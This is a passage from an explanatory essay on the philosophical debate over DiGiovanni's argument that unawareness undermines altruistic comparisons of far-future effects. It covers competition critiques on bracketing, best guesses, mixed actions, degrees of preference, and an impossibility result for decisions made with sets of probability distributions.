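DiGiovanni admits to making up the numbers and says that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The calculations show that the sign can change within these ranges, but they don't independently support the ranges themselves. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that people cannot narrow them.

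### Is the standard too high?

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held an essay competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report 76 entries. The judges were DiGiovanni and the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. They awarded three prizes but withheld a further one of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. One of the judges had written the argument, so their decision is weak evidence that the argument withstands criticism.

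Several entrants thought the normative premise was too demanding. A poor chess player can have a good reason to defend the king without any idea of what a grandmaster would do. By the same reasoning, an altruist could rely on the best evidence available and accept that it is incomplete.

DiGiovanni answers that the premise requires the balance of a person's reasons to favour one act, not that the person know what a better-informed version of themselves would conclude. Having some reason for an act is not enough if there are reasons against it that the person cannot weigh. The chess example seems to support this reply. Defending the king is a good rule because players have seen how millions of games ended, but nobody has a comparable record of how acts affect the very distant future.

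Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers a more practical response. If the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one act over another, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that we also have reasons that don't depend on impartial consequences. If those consequences can't guide us, we have a case for acting on honesty or compassion instead, and someone who ignored the argument might act against both.

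One of the prize-winning essays, published under the name Impartial Partially, proposes changing what counts as an altruistic reason. It defends a form of *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about. We ask separately for each person whether an act would be better or worse for them, and leave out everyone for whom we can't tell. If the act is better for at least one of the remaining people and worse for none of them, we should prefer it. Donating bed nets would then be justified by the children it protects from malaria, provided its effects on everyone else are unclear.

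But the verdict may depend on how we identify people. As Aldred and Tremlett report, Mogensen points out that in the essay's scenario we could invent a name for whoever would have a certain level of well-being if we chose B. Choosing A would then be guaranteed to make that person worse off. DiGiovanni found the essay's approach more plausible than before, but doubts it will give much guidance. Bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we face the same problem of weighing them.

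### Acting on a best guess

Other critics reject the conceptual premise. Michael Dickens, for example, thinks altruists should act as if they had precise probabilities and expected values, even when they can't state them. He argues that unawareness affects every decision. People eat a sandwich for lunch even though nobody has eaten that particular sandwich before and it might be deadly for a reason they have never thought of.

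DiGiovanni treats the sandwich differently because people understand how sandwiches affect them and have a long record of eating them safely. Neither is true of attempts to improve the far future, and altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what would help. For DiGiovanni, imprecision is a problem when the comparison between acts depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

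The canal example makes these two reasons look weaker. In 1820 engineers understood how canals worked, and canals had a good record, so a council that applied both tests would have trusted its figures. Dickens seems right that decisions lie on a continuum from lunch to the far future, and a thirty-year loan falls somewhere in between. But this may give the council reason to trust its own figures less, and it doesn't settle which precise figure an altruist should use.

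Dickens also compares the far future with geopolitics, where skilled forecasters make useful predictions about wars and elections even though they can't list everything that might influence the result. DiGiovanni replies that the far future may depend on quite different kinds of mechanisms. Forecasters also find out within months or years whether they were right, so they can correct their methods, but altruists can't do this for effects thousands of years away.

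A common defence of best guesses is that unknown effects cancel out. If we have no idea whether the unlisted consequences favour A or B, we can treat them as equal and decide using the listed ones. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new consideration against A is evidence about what else we may have missed. It might make further considerations against A more likely, or it might mean that we have now found most of them. It would be a coincidence if these two effects balanced exactly, so we can't keep assuming that the remaining unknowns are equal.

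This is a good objection to assuming equality by default. A Bayesian could accept it and estimate how far the discovery should shift the balance. The dispute then returns to its original question of whether that estimate would be arbitrary.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) suggests that unawareness is a failure to work out what follows from facts we already have. On this view, a new argument gives someone the result of a calculation they had not done. This fits the railway fairly well, because it combined existing things in a new way. West thinks unawareness is therefore more tractable than ignorance of facts about the world. But someone who has not done a calculation may know as little about its result as about an undiscovered fact.

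### Can comparisons survive imprecision?

An altruist can accept sets of distributions and still compare acts. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that any reasonable set includes a distribution on which spending $100 to reduce risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives on average. If every distribution in the set gives a much higher figure, the spending can be better than the alternatives. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly understate how easily such efforts could backfire. The case study can't settle this empirical disagreement because its ranges already allow for backfiring.

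The winning essay, Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), accepts DiGiovanni's rule for comparing acts but uses it against the argument's conclusion. Suppose a donor has two distributions and three possible grants:

| Choice | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Grant X | 10 | 0 |
| Grant Y | 0 | 10 |
| Grant Z | 4 | 4 |
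| Toss a coin between X and Y | 5 | 5 |

No two of the grants are comparable. But the coin toss is better than grant Z under both distributions, so the donor is justified in preferring the toss to Z. Thornley would use the toss only to rule out Z, and does not recommend it. The donor should then choose an act that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, which here means X or Y.

This seems to refute the claim that no preference between acts is ever justified, at least if tossing a coin counts as an act. Its practical value is less clear. Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton doubts people can tell which acts are best under some distribution, and notes that an act that is best under one distribution may look terrible under another. Thornley proposed a test that compares an act with variants on either side of it, but conceded in the comments that the test doesn't rule out acts after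 all.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that the rule gives a single distribution too much influence. In the canal example, the canal and the road are incomparable because one distribution gives the railway a weight of 0.8. If the highest weight were 0.77, the canal would be better under every distribution. Vinding would have preferences come in degrees, and suggests dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two intervals by the sum of their half-widths. For the canal and the road this gives:

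(3.38 − 2) / (1.5 + 0) = 0.92

A score above 1 would mean that the canal's whole interval was above the road's. A score of 0.92 shows how close the canal comes to that, which is more informative than "incomparable". But the midpoint depends only on the two ends of the interval, so it is sensitive to outliers too. If the council added one distribution that put all the weight on the railway, the canal's interval would start at 0.88 and the score would fall to 0.44. Clifton worries that people's sets of distributions have such fuzzy boundaries that even a degree of preference would be indeterminate.

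### An impossibility result

Afonso (2026), in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, asks how an agent whose beliefs are a set of distributions could choose at all. The agent may choose at random, with any probabilities it likes. Afonso proves that no method of choosing meets these three conditions:

- *Consequentialism*: the agent's choice depends only on its set of distributions, each of which gives the probability of every outcome for every act.
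- *Neutral labels*: if two acts swap consequences, the agent swaps the probabilities with which it chooses them.
- *Reflective stability*: if the agent can either behave as it normally would or behave in a way that has different consequences, it always chooses its normal behaviour.

An agent can press one of two buttons, A or B. Under wiring 1, pressing A makes some event happen and pressing B prevents it. Under wiring 2, the effects are reversed. The agent has no probability for either wiring. Swapping the cables turns each wiring into the other, so the set of possibilities stays the same. By the first two conditions, the agent must press each button with 50% probability.

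Now suppose the agent can make the choice itself or leave it to another agent, which presses A with a probability of 75%. The table gives the probability of the event:

| Who chooses | Wiring 1 | Wiring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 50% | 50% |
| The other agent | 75% | 25% |

Reflective stability requires the agent to choose for itself, so it must take 50% and 50% over 75% and 25%.

Afonso then adds a coin toss that takes place after the agent decides who will choose. If the coin lands heads, the buttons work as before. If it lands tails, they do nothing, and the event happens under wiring 1 but not under wiring 2. This time the other agent always presses B.

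| Who chooses | Wiring 1 | Wiring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | ½ × 50% + ½ × 100% = 75% | ½ × 50% + ½ × 0% = 25% |
| The other agent | ½ × 0% + ½ × 100% = 50% | ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50% |

Reflective stability again requires the agent to choose for itself, but that now means taking 75% and 25% over 50% and 50%. The two options are the same as before, and consequentialism doesn't allow the agent to care which of them is its own. The agent would have to make opposite choices from the same set, which is a contradiction.

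People who favour best guesses can avoid this problem by using a single distribution instead of a set. If the agent gives each wiring a probability of one half, the event has a 50% chance whoever chooses. Reflective stability applies only when the consequences differ, so it doesn't apply here. Afonso grants that this may be the answer, and that it may make no sense to be unaware in the way the example supposes.

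A maxmin agent that wants the event to happen would keep the set and give up reflective stability. It prefers 50% and 50% both times, so in the second case it hands the choice to the other agent. It could avoid this by remembering the coin toss and pressing B after heads, to balance what would have happened after tails. Its choice would then depend on a result that can no longer occur, which violates consequentialism.

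Someone who shares DiGiovanni's view can also keep the set of distributions and weaken reflective stability so that it permits, but does not require, the agent to choose for itself. Neither option is better under both wirings, so on this view the agent has no reason to insist on either. Afonso's result is therefore a more serious problem for those who want such a set to determine what to do than for DiGiovanni, who denies that it can.
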